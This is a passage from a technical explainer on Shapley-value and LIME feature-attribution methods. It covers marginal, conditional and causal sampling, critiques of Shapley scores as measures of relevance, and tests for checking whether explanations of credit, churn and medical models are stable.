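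Columns calculated from other columns make this worse. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a feature that is the product of two others. If a method keeps the two original values but draws the product from another row, almost every resulting case is arithmetically impossible. Credit data often includes ratios, such as debt to income, that have the same problem.

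Integrated gradients has less of this problem. The halfway point on the straight line between the two loans above is a loan of £152,500 with repayments of £880, which is at least possible. But the method needs gradients, so it doesn't work on the tree ensembles that lenders often use.

An experiment with outliers shows how impossible cases can distort a ranking of features. In *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020) generated cases with 20 features. In 99 per cent of them, all the features were near 0 or all were near 1. In the rest, the first five features were at the opposite end from the other fifteen. A standard outlier detector identified these outliers perfectly, so a correct explanation should give the first five features the five largest scores. Marginal Shapley values failed this test for a quarter of the outliers when the data had very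 little noise, and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Conditional values failed far less often. Marginal values fail because they are calculated by splicing cases with background rows. Splicing a case near 1 with a row near 0 produces a mixture that the detector flags as an outlier, so the scores also reflect outliers that the method itself created.

### True to the model or true to the data

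Researchers have argued since 2019 over which kind of sampling is right. In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) defend marginal sampling on causal grounds. They distinguish a feature of the real world, such as somebody's rent, from the number entered into the program. Although rent and income are related in the world, changing the rent field leaves the income field as it is. To find out what the program does with an input, they argue, one should set that input and let the others vary as they normally would, as marginal sampling does. On this view, KernelSHAP's shortcut was right, and attempts to improve it with better conditional estimates made it worse.

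Aas and colleagues took Lundberg and Lee's conditional definition as the goal and warned that KernelSHAP can produce completely wrong explanations when features are highly dependent. In one experiment with three features and a linear model, all their conditional estimators beat KernelSHAP when the correlation between features was above 0.05.

Janzing and colleagues also ran experiments on linear models, and found that marginal sampling was more accurate. The two teams defined accuracy differently, so their results don't conflict. Aas and colleagues measured each method's distance from the conditional Shapley values, while Janzing and colleagues measured distance from the coefficient times the feature's deviation from its average, which for a linear model is the marginal Shapley value. The experiments test how well software computes each team's preferred quantity, but they can't show which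 quantity a user should want.

The dispute takes its usual name from the title of a later paper, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020), in which Chen, Janizek and colleagues argue that the choice depends on the application and offer a test for each side. For the case of a bank's applicants, they trained a logistic regression to predict default on LendingClub loans, then reset each applicant's features to the average one at a time, starting with the highest-scoring feature. The predicted risk fell much faster when features were ranked by their marginal scores. This result was almost guaranteed, because resetting a feature to its average in such a model changes the log odds by exactly its marginal score. The test still fairly illustrates that changing an input the model does not use does not change its prediction.

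Their other test concerned biology, where the model is only a means of learning about the world. They took real measurements of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients, picked 40 genes at random and simulated a drug response that depended on those 40. A sparse linear model tends to put its weight on one gene from each correlated group, sometimes the wrong one. Conditional scores spread the credit across the group, so they recovered more of the 40 than marginal scores did. But the team got a similar improvement with marginal scores by fitting a different linear model that spreads weight across correlated features. Fitting that model took seconds, while the conditional calculation took six hours on a laptop.

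A compliance officer has a stronger reason to want conditional scores, because a model can depend on a sensitive feature through its proxies. Frye and colleagues trained a network to predict whether people earned more than $50,000, then retrained it with a penalty for using sex as an input. The new network made the same predictions as the original for 98.5 per cent of people. Its marginal score for sex was zero, but the two networks had similar conditional scores. So a zero marginal score for sex doesn't show that a model treats men and women alike. A non-zero conditional score doesn't prove misconduct, though, because any model that uses income will have one for sex in a population where men earn more.

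Conditional scores also depend on which columns someone chooses to include. Suppose the small model's data gains a third column that is an exact copy of $x_2$, and the model ignores both $x_2$ and the copy. By the formulas that Kumar and colleagues derive for duplicated features, the conditional score of $x_1$ falls from 0.6 to about 0.47, and $x_2$ and its copy get about 0.27 each. The predictions haven't changed, but more than half of the credit now goes to columns that the model doesn't use. Marginal scores stay at 1, 0 and 0. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a catch-22 and see it as a reason to distrust Shapley values in general.

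Chen and colleagues' answer seems more useful, at least for someone who has already written down what question the explanation should answer. A developer who wants to know which inputs the model responds to should use marginal scores and watch for impossible combinations of inputs. Conditional scores suit someone who wants to know what information the predictions carry. But many users want to know what makes customers default or leave, and neither kind of score shows that.

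### Causal versions

Conditional sampling takes no account of why two features are correlated. If $x_2$ is 1, it expects a higher $x_1$, whether $x_2$ causes $x_1$, $x_1$ causes $x_2$ or something else causes both. The causal Shapley values proposed by Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, replace the conditional expectation with $E[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)]$, the average output if someone intervened in the world and set the features in $S$ to their values. For the small model, their formulas give:

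| Reason for the correlation | Score of $x_1$ | Score of $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ causes $x_2$ | 1 | 0 |
| Something else causes both | 1 | 0 |
| $x_2$ causes $x_1$ | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Each affects the other | 0.6 | 0.4 |

The feature the model doesn't use gets credit only if changing it would change the feature the model uses. A variant, asymmetric Shapley values, counts only orders in which causes come before their effects. If $x_2$ causes $x_1$, this variant gives 0.2 to $x_1$ and 0.8 to $x_2$.

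The term "interventional" can be misleading. Many papers and some SHAP tools use it for marginal sampling, because Janzing and colleagues define the intervention as a change to the program's inputs. Heskes and colleagues instead consider interventions on the real-world features, and use "causal" to distinguish their approach.

Their demonstration used bicycle hire in Washington, D.C. On 10 October and 3 December 2012 the temperature was about 13°C, and their model predicted 6,117 and 6,241 hires. Marginal scores explained both predictions in nearly the same way, by temperature. But 13°C is cool for October and warm for December. The causal scores, which treated season as a cause of the weather, attributed the predictions to both season and temperature, so the two days had different explanations. Heskes and colleagues find this more natural, though they hadn't tested it with users.

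The analyst needs only a rough causal order (season before weather, say) rather than a complete causal diagram, plus a judgement about whether features at the same level share a hidden cause or influence each other. An error in that judgement directly affects the scores, and the asymmetric version is especially sensitive. For a model that outputs 1 when exactly one of two independent yes/no features is true, each feature scores ¼ when the output is 1. Adding a causal arrow of zero strength from $x_1$ to $x_2$ doesn't change the data, but it changes the scores to 0 for $x_1$ and ½ for $x_2$.

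Even with the right diagram, causal Shapley values describe effects on the model's prediction. *Null importance* (2026), a paper on the different meanings of irrelevance, defines a feature as causally relevant if setting it changes the distribution of the outcome itself. A feature could therefore have a large causal Shapley value in a bad model but no effect on whether anyone defaults.

### A simulation by Bank of England staff

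Few business datasets have independent features, and a simulation suggests that very little correlation is enough to cause problems. Cickovic and Serafino reported it in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They generated two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated ones. Most of the correlations were weak, with a median absolute value of about 0.20, which they consider typical of credit-risk and economic data. In both datasets the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

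They fitted linear regression, a random forest, gradient boosting and a neural network to each dataset, and applied SHAP, LIME, partial dependence and permutation importance to each model. They used Spearman's rank correlation to compare each method's ranking of features with the ranking of the weights they had used to generate the outcome, and repeated the exercise 500 times. The correlation is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. Moving the top feature in a list of ten to the bottom, and everything else up one place, gives 0.45.

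With independent features, agreement on the top ten was close to 1 for every method. With correlated features, median agreement typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Top-three features often dropped far down the list or out of the top ten, and features with little or no weight took their places. Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods obscure "the true drivers of a model's behaviour" and are unreliable under realistic conditions.

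The simulation doesn't quite support that wording. It judged explanations against the process that generated the data, and a fitted model may use the features differently. Suppose the outcome depends on loan amount alone, but a random forest makes half its splits on monthly repayment because the two columns are nearly interchangeable. An explainer that gives repayment half the credit describes the forest correctly but scores lower in this test.

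The linear case allows a sharper check, because one can work out what the methods do with a formula $\sum_i w_i x_i$. Its partial dependence lines have slopes $w_i$, shuffling a column adds $2w_i^2\,\mathrm{Var}(x_i)$ to the mean squared error, and the marginal SHAP score is $w_i(x_i-E[x_i])$. None of these expressions contains a correlation, so applying the three methods to the true formula instead of a fitted model would recover the true ranking in both datasets, provided that the features had equal spread. LIME should come close too, since it fits a line to something already linear. The errors must therefore come from the fitted models, which either learned different weights or gave strange outputs for impossible combinations of feature values. Only the strange outputs are a fault of the explanation method. Differences in spread, or true weights so close that small errors reorder them,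 could also have lowered the agreement.

Coding the true formula directly can separate these errors. *VARSHAP* (Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues, 2025) tested explainers on hand-written formulas as well as trained networks for this reason. The same control would show how much of the fall in the Bank staff's simulation is due to the explainers.

The simulation's practical warning still holds for risk managers, who have only the fitted model to work with. When features are correlated, someone who reads a SHAP ranking as a list of what drives defaults will often be wrong, whether the error comes from SHAP or from the model. Other equally accurate models might also give different rankings. The simulation is much weaker evidence that SHAP misdescribes the model itself.

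### How far the remedies go

Cickovic and Serafino suggest sorting correlated features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting one score for each group. In the small model, the scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ add up to 1 under both marginal and conditional sampling, so putting them in one group removes the disagreement. The disagreement returns when features in different groups are correlated. Aas and colleagues tried grouping on a mortgage-default model with 28 features taken from customers' bank accounts. They sorted the features into 12 groups by rank correlation and added up the scores in each. For one borrower, the group that raised the predicted risk most under their conditional method was the one that lowered it most under KernelSHAP.

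Other software, such as *groupShapley* (2021), computes Shapley values for the groups themselves. This solves the problem of duplicated columns if the copies are in the same group. But grouping hides detail that some users need. A score for "socioeconomic status" doesn't show a compliance officer how much postcode contributed, or show a developer which column to remove.

Every team should report its background data, which takes almost no effort. The scores must add up to the prediction minus the background average. For a customer-loss prediction of 0.70, they add up to 0.50 if the background is all customers, with an average prediction of 0.20. If the background is only customers the model has flagged, with an average of 0.60, they add up to 0.10, and some may change sign. Even "marginal sampling from the training data" is ambiguous, because an explainer can draw the absent features together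 from one row or draw each column separately. Sundararajan and Najmi consider two yes/no features that always agree, each true half the time, and a model that multiplies them. The average output is 0.5 with whole rows and 0.25 with separate columns, so the scores for a case where both features are true add up to 0.5 or 0.75.

A useful record therefore gives the source and date of the background rows, any filter applied to them, the number of rows, how the tool samples them, and the average prediction. The ten-item checklist that Sarpong and Commey propose for research papers covers similar choices. With this record, someone else can reproduce the scores and see what comparison they are based on, but the calculation still includes the impossible loans.

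Gajewski and colleagues have a different objection to background data. Because SHAP draws on the whole dataset, one patient's score can change when the model's predictions change for patients who are nothing like that patient. Their alternative makes small random changes to the case being explained. Its score measures how much fixing a feature reduces the spread of the resulting predictions, rather than how far the feature moves the prediction up or down. In a linear model, this reduction depends on the square of the feature's coefficient, so the score no longer shows whether the feature raised or lowered the prediction.

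Conditional methods remove the impossible cases if the estimate of how features vary together is good, but a good estimate is hard to get with many columns. The obvious approach is to average over past cases that match the known features exactly, but with continuous data there usually aren't any. If every value in a row is unique, the first feature revealed identifies the case and gets all the credit, so all the features end up with equal scores. Sundararajan and Najmi showed this on the scikit-learn diabetes data with a linear model that used three of ten features. The other seven got credit too, and after they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten scores were identical. Accepting near matches helps, but the scores then depend on how close a match has to be.

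Better estimators assume a bell-shaped joint distribution, weight past cases by their similarity or train a second model to fill the gaps. The *shapr* (2025) package makes conditional methods available in R and Python, and *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) also estimates these scores, using large models pretrained on tables. All of these methods add a second model to the one being explained, and its errors end up in the scores. One sensible compromise is to show both kinds of score. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) develops a way to separate the part of a score that comes from the model from the part that comes from dependence between features. In the rent example, a reader who saw 0 beside 0.4 would know that the model does not use rent but that rent is related to something it does use.

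Causal methods are harder still to apply because they rely on quantities that involve interventions. *cc-Shapley* (2026) explains that these are harder to estimate than ordinary conditional averages, although the two coincide in some special cases. Cickovic and Serafino consider both conditional and causal SHAP impractical for routine use, and prefer to test how a model's output changes under planned "what if" changes to its inputs. These changes need the same care, since raising the loan amount alone creates another loan that nobody would make. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues left causal versions out of their comparison for live fraud screening because such systems must answer within milliseconds. None of the eight versions they tested made analysts' decisions more accurate.

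## What exact Shapley scores cannot tell you

When a model's features are independent and few enough for an explainer to compute every Shapley value exactly, marginal and conditional sampling agree, and reruns give identical scores. These scores can still mislead someone who wants to know which features determined a prediction, or how changing the inputs would affect it.

### A deciding feature with a score of zero

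In *Explainability is Not a Game*, Marques-Silva and Huang imagine a small college that predicts how many extra-curricular activities each student will take up. Its model uses three features: whether the student is an honours student, whether she comes from an urban household, and her field of study. These features give only twelve kinds of student, so the whole model fits in a table.

| Field | Not honours, non-urban | Not honours, urban | Honours, non-urban | Honours, urban |
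|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Arts | 4 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| Sciences | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The prediction to explain is a 1 for an urban honours student in the sciences. Every honours student gets a 1, so her honours status alone guarantees this prediction. Without it the prediction would be 0, while a different field or household would not change it.

Logic gives a precise version of this judgement. Write $v$ for the student's own values. A set of features $S$ is sufficient if fixing those features guarantees the prediction, whatever the others are:

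$$\text{for every } x:\quad x_i=v_i \text{ for all } i\in S\ \Rightarrow\ f(x)=f(v).$$

A sufficient set is minimal if dropping any feature from it breaks the guarantee. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one minimal sufficient set, and irrelevant otherwise. Here the only minimal sufficient set is honours status alone. Honours status and household together are also sufficient, but that set is not minimal because household can be dropped.

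Shapley values use averages instead of guarantees. The next table gives both for every subset, with all twelve kinds of student equally common.

| Known about the student | Matching rows | Average prediction | Is 1 guaranteed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 1.42 | No |
| Honours | 6 | 1 | Yes |
| Urban | 6 | 1.67 | No |
| Sciences | 4 | 0.50 | No |
| Honours, urban | 3 | 1 | Yes |
| Honours, sciences | 2 | 1 | Yes |
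| Urban, sciences | 2 | 0.50 | No |
| All three | 1 | 1 | Yes |

Three features have six possible orders. In the two orders that reveal honours status first, the average falls from 1.42 to 1, a change of −5/12. If only the household is known beforehand, the change is −2/3. If only the field is known, it is +1/2, and in the two orders that reveal honours status last it is again +1/2. The total is

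$$2\left(-\tfrac{5}{12}\right)-\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{1}{2}+2\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)=0,$$

so the feature that decides the prediction scores exactly zero. Household gets 0.08 and field gets −0.50, though both are irrelevant.

The cancellation depends on the 4 and the 7, which are predictions for arts students outside the honours group. Marques-Silva and Huang also consider a model that replaces them with 2 and 3 but treats honours students as the first model does. Honours status then scores 0.28, household 0.03 and field −0.22, which puts honours first.

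Such a complete reversal, where every relevant feature scores zero and every irrelevant one has a nonzero score, never happens in a model with four yes/no features and a yes/no output. Milder reversals, where some irrelevant feature has a larger absolute score than some relevant one, are common. In *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI*, Huang and Marques-Silva (2023) found them in 151 of the 768 possible inputs (19.7 per cent) to a published decision tree for diagnosing meningitis, and in 16.8 per cent of the inputs to another published tree. On five models built from public datasets, the share ranged from 11.5 to 33.3 per cent of the cases tested. These counts include reversals between tiny scores, and the two tree figures give every combination of symptoms equal weight, however rare it is among patients.

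### The reply about averages

Defenders of Shapley values can reply that the scores explain the gap between a prediction and the average prediction, rather than the prediction itself. *Explainable AI* (2024), a lecture for statisticians, presents them this way. For the honours student that gap is −0.42. The average prediction for science students is only 0.50, so her field is a good reason for a below-average prediction. The score of −0.50 is misleading if someone reads it as the reason the model predicted 1.

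A case in the meningitis tree supports this reply. For one patient, age together with either vomiting or area of residence is enough to determine the prediction. The patient's lack of petechiae, a rash of small spots, is irrelevant, yet it scores −0.14, while vomiting and area score 0.04 each. For another patient with the same prediction, having the rash is sufficient by itself, so the first patient's lack of it counts against the prediction. A doctor might well want to know that the tree made the prediction despite this, but a list of minimal sufficient sets leaves it out.

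Huang and Marques-Silva argue that no interpretation can make Shapley scores safe for decision-makers if a deciding feature gets zero and a feature with no part in the explanation gets the largest score. This is their answer to the objection that relevance and Shapley values measure different things. They also quote Štrumbelj and Kononenko, early advocates of the method, who promised in a 2010 paper that any feature with "no influence on the prediction" would get a contribution of zero.

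The dummy axiom is weaker than that. It guarantees a score of zero only for a feature that adds nothing to any subset, and household affects the output for arts students outside the honours group, so its score of 0.08 breaks no axiom. But most readers would take "the prediction" to mean this student's prediction, and on that reading the claim is false. The counterexample is therefore a good argument against describing Shapley values as measures of what decided a case, but it doesn't show that they divide the gap from the average wrongly. Kumar and colleagues had already warned in 2020 that the game-theoretic problem Shapley values solve doesn't match most of the uses people propose for them.

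### Replacing averages with guarantees

Critics also objected that the counterexamples were hand-picked and treated classes as numbers, as *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) acknowledges. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva, 2026) includes examples with numerical outputs, one of them a continuous function, in which the only relevant feature still scores zero. One counterexample refutes a guarantee, but it can't show how often the scores would mislead a bank's staff.

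In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) argue for keeping Shapley's formula but changing the value function. In the version set out in 2026, the value function $v(S)$ is 1 if the feature set $S$ is sufficient and 0 if it isn't. Honours status then scores 1 and the other two features score 0. In general, a feature scores zero exactly when it is irrelevant.

This repair loses some information. The new scores add up to 1, so they no longer account for the gap between the prediction and the average. Adding a feature to a sufficient set never makes it insufficient, so the scores also can't be negative, and the missing rash would score zero.

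For a numerical prediction, someone also has to decide which outputs count as the same. In the customer-loss model, each feature is either at its baseline or at the customer's own value. If only outputs within 0.05 of 0.70 count as the same, neither feature is sufficient alone, and each scores one half. If the tolerance is 0.35, time since login is sufficient alone, because with it at the customer's value the prediction never falls below 0.40. The score for support calls is then zero.

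Checking a guarantee over every possible input is too slow for complex models. The team's software, nuSHAP, can instead check a sample of cases, such as the training data. This creates a problem similar to that of exact matching in conditional sampling. If no other applicant in the sample has exactly the same income, income looks sufficient only because there is no other row to test it against. In his conference talk *Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, Marques-Silva (2026) notes that the conditions can use comparisons other than equality, so an income range could replace the exact figure.

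Létoffé and colleagues compared nuSHAP's rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets, using a measure of agreement on the top five features that runs from 0 to about 1. Average agreement for each dataset ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. For the three ensembles of boosted trees, it ranged from 0.05 to 0.43, depending on the dataset and on whether the ranking ignored the signs of the SHAP scores. They conclude there is "essentially no correlation" between the two rankings, which is too strong for the simplest models. The comparison also can't show which ranking would be more useful.

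### Same score, opposite response

Relevance concerns which features keep a prediction the same when their values are fixed. A user may instead want to know whether the prediction would rise or fall if one feature changed slightly. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that many attribution methods can't be guaranteed to answer this question better than random guessing.

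Their main theorem applies to methods that are complete and linear. Completeness is the efficiency axiom, and linearity concerns models without interactions, which are sums of one-feature functions:

$$f(x)=f_1(x_1)+\dots+f_d(x_d).$$

For such a model, feature $j$ must get the score it would get if $f_j$ were the whole model. Marginal SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

The theorem also needs a rich enough class of models. For any behaviour the user asks about near the case, the class must contain models that behave that way there and are piecewise linear elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size qualify. Finally, the feature must be able to vary around the case, and some of the background data must lie outside that neighbourhood, as it nearly always does.

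Two models that each use a single feature, days since last login, show why the scores fail. Half the background customers logged in today and half logged in 90 days ago. The prediction to explain is for a customer who last logged in 30 days ago.

| Days since last login | 0 | 20 | 30 (this customer) | 40 | 90 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction, model A | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Prediction, model B | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |

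Both models predict 0.50 for the customer and average 0.20 over the background, so the feature scores 0.30 in both. But if the customer had logged in ten days later, model A's prediction would fall to 0.40 and model B's would rise to 0.60. Both models have a simple shape, with a single peak at about 40 days in A and 20 days in B.

The proof generalises this construction. Near the case, the model can take any shape. Further away, one can raise or lower its outputs until the background average produces whatever score one likes. A rule that uses only the score must therefore treat models A and B alike. If it answers "rising" with probability $h$, it is right about A with probability $h$ and right about B with probability $1-h$. The two add up to 1, just as they would for a coin. In the language of statistical tests,

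$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}.$$

The theorem as stated doesn't cover tree ensembles, because their outputs change in steps. But the example still applies to them, since a tree with five leaves could produce either row of the table.

This worst-case result describes how each rule performs on the least favourable models in the class, so scores may still be informative about a typical credit model. If the model is linear, for instance, anyone who knows a feature's background average can recover its coefficient exactly by dividing its marginal score by the difference between its value and that average. Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average performance. For curves of the form $ax^n-x$, with $a$ drawn from a normal distribution, they proved that under certain conditions the score and the slope have opposite signs for between a quarter and a half of the models.

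They then ran experiments on eight standard datasets of tables and images, with ten trained networks for each. They moved one feature at a time by up to a tenth of its range in either direction and recorded how the model's output changed. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing at predicting whether raising a feature would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that feature.

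In the test of direction, a high score counted as a sign that raising the feature would raise the output. This was harsher than necessary. Even in a linear model, that inference fails when the feature is below its average, because a positive coefficient then gives a negative score. A user who took the average into account could have done better on nearly linear models. But the test matches how people use the scores. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's hazard ratio, a measure of patient survival.

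### Methods outside the theorem

The theorem doesn't cover methods that describe only the model's local behaviour. Bilodeau and colleagues discuss three of these: the plain gradient, LIME and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over slightly altered copies of the case. For a small enough change, the gradient always shows whether the output is sensitive to a feature. On simple tabular data the three methods could outperform SHAP and integrated gradients, but on images they did no better than guessing. Local methods are also unreliable for larger changes. In model A, the slope is upward at 30 days, but the prediction is lower at 90 days than at 30.

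The theorem does not cover conditional Shapley values, because they violate its linearity condition. In the earlier model that outputs $x_1$ and ignores $x_2$, they gave $x_2$ a score of 0.4, whereas linearity would require zero. Conditional values still have the same problem, though. With a single feature there is nothing to condition on, so models A and B get the same conditional scores too.

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question precisely and then running the model on the changed inputs. Two extra predictions, at 20 and 40 days, are enough to tell model A from model B. Testing many features over a wider range of changes takes more runs, but each result is the model's actual output at that point. The user still has to choose changes that could really happen.

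### Interactions that disappear in the total

Two features interact when the effect of one depends on the other. In the customer-loss example, the interaction is the further 0.20 that support calls and time since login add only together:

$$v(\{C,L\})-v(\{C\})-v(\{L\})+v(\varnothing)=0.70-0.30-0.40+0.20=0.20.$$

Each feature's score includes half of the interaction, but the scores of 0.20 and 0.30 don't show that there was one. Any model gets the same two scores if it predicts 0.20 at the baseline, 0.70 with both features changed, and 0.10 more with only time since login changed than with only support calls changed. The table compares three such models, using a fixed baseline so that every entry is an actual model output.

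| | Features reinforce each other | Features act separately | Features overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither present | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Support calls only | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Time since login only | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| Both present | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
| Interaction | +0.20 | 0 | −0.40 |
| Scores (calls, login) | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.30 | 0.20, 0.30 |
| Fall if calls return to baseline | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0 |
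| Fall if login returns to baseline | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.10 |

Each score equals the fall in the prediction from resetting that feature only when the features act separately. When they overlap, resetting support calls does not change the prediction, even though their score is 0.20. With a threshold of 0.50 for phoning customers, resetting either feature would cancel the call in the reinforcing model, but in the overlapping model the company would still phone the customer unless both were reset.

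An interaction can also give a feature a Shapley score of zero even though the feature affects the output. Létoffé and colleagues describe a model with two yes/no features that outputs 1 whenever feature 1 is on. When feature 1 is off, it outputs −½ if feature 2 is off and 1½ if feature 2 is on. When both features are on, revealing feature 1 first raises the average output by ¼, and revealing it second lowers the average by ¼. These changes cancel out, so feature 1 scores zero, although switching it off would change the output from 1 to 1½.

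Reporting the interaction as a separate number would distinguish the three customer-loss models. This works well for two features, which form one pair, but thirty features form 435 pairs, and interactions can involve three or more features at once. A developer can calculate the interactions for a few suspected pairs. Someone reviewing a single case will usually learn more by resetting the features in question, separately and then together.

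### What a user may conclude from a score

Suppose the exact marginal scores are 0.30 for time since login and 0.20 for support calls. Some common conclusions follow from these scores, but others need a separate check.

| Conclusion | Does it follow? | Check |
|---|---|---|
| With the other features' scores, these account for the whole gap between the prediction and the background average | Yes | None needed |
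| The model uses time since login | Yes, though perhaps only for customers unlike this one | None needed |
| A feature with a score of zero has no effect on this prediction | No | Change the feature and rerun the model |
| Time since login did more than support calls to put this customer above the threshold | No | Reset each feature, then both, and compare the decisions |
| A more recent login would lower the prediction | No | Run the model with a more recent date |
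| Resetting time since login would lower the prediction by 0.30 | Only if it has no interactions and the comparison uses a fixed baseline | Run the model with the baseline value |
| Getting the customer to log in would make them less likely to leave | No, whatever the model predicts | Test the action on real customers |

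## Checking whether the scores are stable and match the model

Suppose a lender plans to show its loan officers the three highest-scoring features for each application. The list may change when nothing relevant has changed, or it may be stable but misdescribe the model. The six tests below check for both problems. They start with sampling error, because interpreting the later results requires knowing how much the scores vary by chance.

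| Test | What it detects | What counts as failure | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun with new random seeds | Sampling error in the explainer | The listed features or their order change | Take more samples, or report close scores as tied |
| Draw new background rows | Dependence on which rows happened to be drawn | The list changes more than it did between seeds | Use more rows, or all the training data |
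| Refit equally accurate models | Reasons peculiar to one model | Other models have different leading features | Present the scores as facts about the deployed model only |
| Run a second explainer | Mismatched settings, or methods that answer different questions | The two disagree after their settings match | Decide which question the user has, then test the model directly |
| Randomise the model | Scores that don't depend on what the model learned | A model trained on shuffled outcomes gets similar scores | Look for a software fault; if there is none, drop the explainer |
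| Plant a feature with a known effect | Wrong scores | The planted feature's score is off by more than the sampling error | Correct the settings or change the explainer |

Which changes in the scores matter depends on what people will see. The lender should worry if the top three features change, and a compliance officer watching one sensitive feature should worry if its score changes sign.

### New random seeds

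KernelSHAP and LIME use random samples, so a second run gives somewhat different scores. The simplest Shapley estimator shows how large this sampling error can be. For each feature, it draws random subsets of the other features, records how much the output changes when the feature joins each subset, and averages the changes. The average of $n$ independent changes with standard deviation $\sigma$ has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, and *SHAP@k* (2023) gives the usual 95 per cent interval of 1.96 standard errors on either side.

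Suppose single contributions have a standard deviation of 0.10, and 100 samples per feature produce scores of 0.052 and 0.045. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.10^2}{100}+\frac{0.10^2}{100}}\approx 0.014.$$

The gap between the scores is 0.007, or half a standard error, so this run can't establish which feature matters more. Even if 0.052 and 0.045 were the true scores, about 31 per cent of reruns would put them in the wrong order. For the gap to equal two standard errors, the estimator needs

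$$n=\frac{2\times 0.10^2\times 2^2}{0.007^2}\approx 1{,}600$$

samples per feature, and then about 2 per cent of reruns would get the order wrong. Each contribution takes at least two runs of the model, so with thirty features this comes to about 96,000 runs for one applicant. It is often more sensible to report the two features as tied.

KernelSHAP's error also shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In an example in *Shapley Values* (2025), the standard formula for this error was already accurate at 256 samples. Experiments in *Improving KernelSHAP* (2020) found that the error was mostly random variation rather than bias, so more samples reduce it. Sampling subsets in complementary pairs also helps. But KernelSHAP estimates all the scores from the same subsets, so the errors in two features' scores can be correlated and the calculation above is only approximate.

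Fixing the random seed makes the output repeatable without making it more accurate. A better approach is to test which ranks the sample supports. Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, compare the top feature with each of the others, adjusting for having chosen it because it scored highest. If it scores significantly higher than all of them, they test the second feature against those below it, and so on until a feature fails. The result might be 90 per cent confidence that the first two ranks are correct, with the rest undecided. They also provide methods that keep sampling until the top ranks pass. These need adjusted tests, because stopping as soon as an ordinary test succeeds produces too many false rankings.

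The variation between reruns can also serve as a baseline for judging other changes. In *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, Patel (2026) trained a random forest on US census data, then replaced people's ages with the midpoints of age bands without retraining the model. Patel compared the resulting change in the age score with the change from rerunning the explainer, for the same 120 people. KernelSHAP's change was larger than its rerun variation for all six ways of forming the bands. LIME's was larger for only two, so without this comparison Patel would have mistaken noise for an effect of the banding in the other four. LIME was 2.5 to 4.6 times less consistent between reruns than KernelSHAP, although the two explainers had different computing budgets.

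### The width of LIME's neighbourhood

LIME's scores also depend on the neighbourhood width $\sigma$, which sets how local its fit is. The earlier model A predicts that customers who last logged in 0, 20, 30, 40 and 90 days ago have a 0.10, 0.40, 0.50, 0.60 and 0.30 chance of leaving. For the customer at 30 days, a line fitted to the copies at 20, 30 and 40 days rises by 0.10 for every ten days. A line that gives all five copies equal weight rises by 0.012 for every ten days. Both lines fit their own neighbourhoods correctly, so taking more samples won't make them agree.

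A narrow neighbourhood describes the model's behaviour near the case better, but it gives most of the copies almost no weight. The scores then depend on few effective samples and vary more between runs. *GLIME* (2023) explains LIME's instability on images this way. In tests for *OptiLIME* (2020), widening the neighbourhood made the scores steadier, but the line fitted the model less well. *Conditional Local Importance by Quantile Expectations* (2024) notes that there is no widely accepted way to choose the width. Trying many widths also means running LIME many times, and *Green LIME* (2025) tries to reduce the computation this takes.

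An example in *Locally Invariant Explanations* (2022) shows that the width of the neighbourhood matters most near the boundary between two classes, where narrow and wide neighbourhoods gave very different scores. This is a problem for lenders, because borderline applications are often the ones that staff review. LIME usually reports only a few features, which makes the problem worse. For *S-LIME* (2021), researchers ran LIME 100 times on one case from a breast-cancer dataset, requesting five features each time, and only three features appeared consistently.

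A LIME user should therefore repeat the run at half the width and at twice the width. If a leading feature changes sign or drops off the list, LIME can't give a useful answer until the user decides what size of input change they are interested in. Running the model on inputs changed by that amount would usually be simpler than using LIME.

### New background rows

TreeSHAP doesn't randomly sample feature subsets, so it passes the seed test automatically, but the variant that uses separate background data still depends on which rows are drawn. If predictions have a standard deviation of 0.20 across customers, the average over 100 random rows has a standard error of 0.02. The total that the scores must add up to varies by about that much between draws. A test that redraws the background rows should take them from the same population as the originals.

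Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, explained each case with five different draws of 100 rows, a sample size that SHAP's own tutorials often use. In their example from German credit data, the model predicts with high confidence that an applicant should be refused. One run lists the main reasons as the credit amount, existing credit lines and loan duration. Another run, for the same model, applicant and prediction, instead lists savings, the state of the current account and credit history.

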